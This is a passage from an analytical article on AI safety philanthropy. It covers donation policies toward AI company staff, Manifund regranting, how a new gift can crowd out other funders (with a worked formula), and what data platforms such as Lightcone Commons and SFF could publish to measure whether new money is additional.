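Some organizations that might benefit restrict donations from AI companies or their staff. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't currently take personal donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

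Regranting makes such a policy hard to apply. Three regrantors gave the Tarbell Center $28,000 in June 2026, but Manifund hasn't published whose money they were spending. Nothing suggests that it came from AI company employees, but if an employee funded a regrantor's budget anonymously, the grantee couldn't tell from the page. Manifund could solve this by asking donors where they work and telling grantees who ask whether their policies rule out the money.

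Wealthy AI company staff may also add to the number of donors without funding a wider range of projects. Transformer wrote that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, would probably receive little of this money. Lightcone Commons might direct money to a wider range of projects than an adviser would, because its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both strong critics of the AI companies. But an Anthropic employee would have to choose to follow their judgment.

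### When a new gift replaces an old one

A new donor's gift can also cause another funder to give less, an effect economists call displacement or crowding out. Suppose a project needs $200,000, a large funder is ready to pay all of it, and a new donor then gives $50,000. The gift's effect depends on how the large funder responds.

| The large funder's response | Extra money for the project | Extra money for other AI safety projects |
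|---|---|---|
| Still gives $200,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Cuts its grant by $50,000 and funds other AI safety projects | $0 | $50,000 |
| Cuts its grant by $50,000 and funds another cause | $0 | $0 |

More generally, if the gift is *g*, the large funder cuts its grant by a share *d* of the gift, and a share *s* of the money it saves stays in AI safety, then

extra money for the project = *g* × (1 − *d*)

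extra money for AI safety = *g* × (1 − *d* × (1 − *s*))

If the gift is $50,000, *d* is 60% and *s* is 80%, the project gains $20,000 and the field gains $44,000. Displacement therefore matters much more to a donor who cares about a particular project than to one who wants to help AI safety in general. The formulas assume that the donor would not otherwise have given the money to AI safety. If the donor would have given the same $50,000 to another AI safety project, the field gains nothing from the switch and may lose a little.

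Displacement also undermines the case for new decision-makers. In the table's second row, the donor chose the project, but the large funder decided where the extra $50,000 went. Any judgment of the regrantors who gave Forethought $365,000 therefore depends heavily on whether someone else would have funded it.

Under Lightcone Commons' rules, funders who share the cost of a project spend what they save on projects further down their lists. This is good for coordination, but a new funder with the same tastes as Tallinn mainly helps fund more of Tallinn's list. A funder changes which projects get money by ranking ones that the others left out. By contrast, SFF's matching pledge for Lightcone Infrastructure adds 12.5 cents of SFF money for each dollar the public gives.

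Small gifts sometimes attract large funders, as Nanda's regrant for Gavin Leech's review did. There is also some evidence that a large gift can discourage other funders. SFF's evaluators may have recommended little of Tallinn's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in late 2023 because the Future of Life Institute was already giving it much more, though they may just have liked the Centre less.

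Displacement is less likely for projects that a large funder has turned down or dropped. Good Ventures no longer funds Lightcone Infrastructure, so public donations to Lightcone can't lead Good Ventures to give less, although they could still lead SFF to give less.

Displacement can also happen over time. In December 2025, Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that if Anthropic's staff were about to give a lot to similar causes, his own donations would go much further in the next few months than in a few years. He thought he should probably give more that year, but acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, a public offering could take a long time, or the employees might want to fund other things. The offering came within a year, but the other doubts remain.

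Large funders may be reasoning the same way. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. So the prospect of new donors may already have led an existing donor to give more. But Coefficient could then have less left to spend in the years when the new donors are deciding what to fund.

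### What data would settle it

Manifund could answer much of this question without naming donors. Each year, it could publish how much of the regranting money came from people who had given to AI safety before, from funds such as AISTOF, and from AI company staff. It already shows how much each project raised overall, so it could also add up the public's gifts across all projects in 2025, including projects that regrantors did not fund.

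It is harder to find out whether the money is additional, because that depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Habryka already talks to every new funder before they join. He could ask each one where they would give the money if Lightcone Commons didn't exist, record the answer, and compare it with their total giving a year or two later. Some funders would give answers that flatter the platform, but fewer would if he asked before describing its advantages.

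For Tallinn and Moskovitz, the important figure is each donor's total giving across all channels. SFF allocated $34.33 million in 2025, and Manifund lists Tallinn as SFF's only funder that year. If his SFF giving fell by $10 million in 2026 while he put $10 million into Lightcone Commons, he probably moved the money. If his SFF giving stayed the same, there would be a much stronger case that the $10 million was additional, though a rise in the value of his investments could also explain the increase. SFF's 2026 total can't be used to check this because it will include Moskovitz's money, so SFF would have to report the two funders separately. Moskovitz's gifts would need the same comparison with Coefficient's budget.

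The S-process software could also measure part of the displacement. Lightcone Commons already lets funders simulate how they would split the cost of grants. After a round closes, its staff could remove one funder, rerun the calculation with everyone else's budgets and rankings unchanged, and see which grants shrink or disappear. That would show what the funder's money paid for within the round, but not whether the others would have given more without that funder or what any of them would have done outside the round.

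These records would be most useful if they covered AI company staff. Most of Anthropic's employees haven't yet been able to give on a large scale, so a platform that asked about their giving plans before spring 2027 could later compare those plans with what they did.
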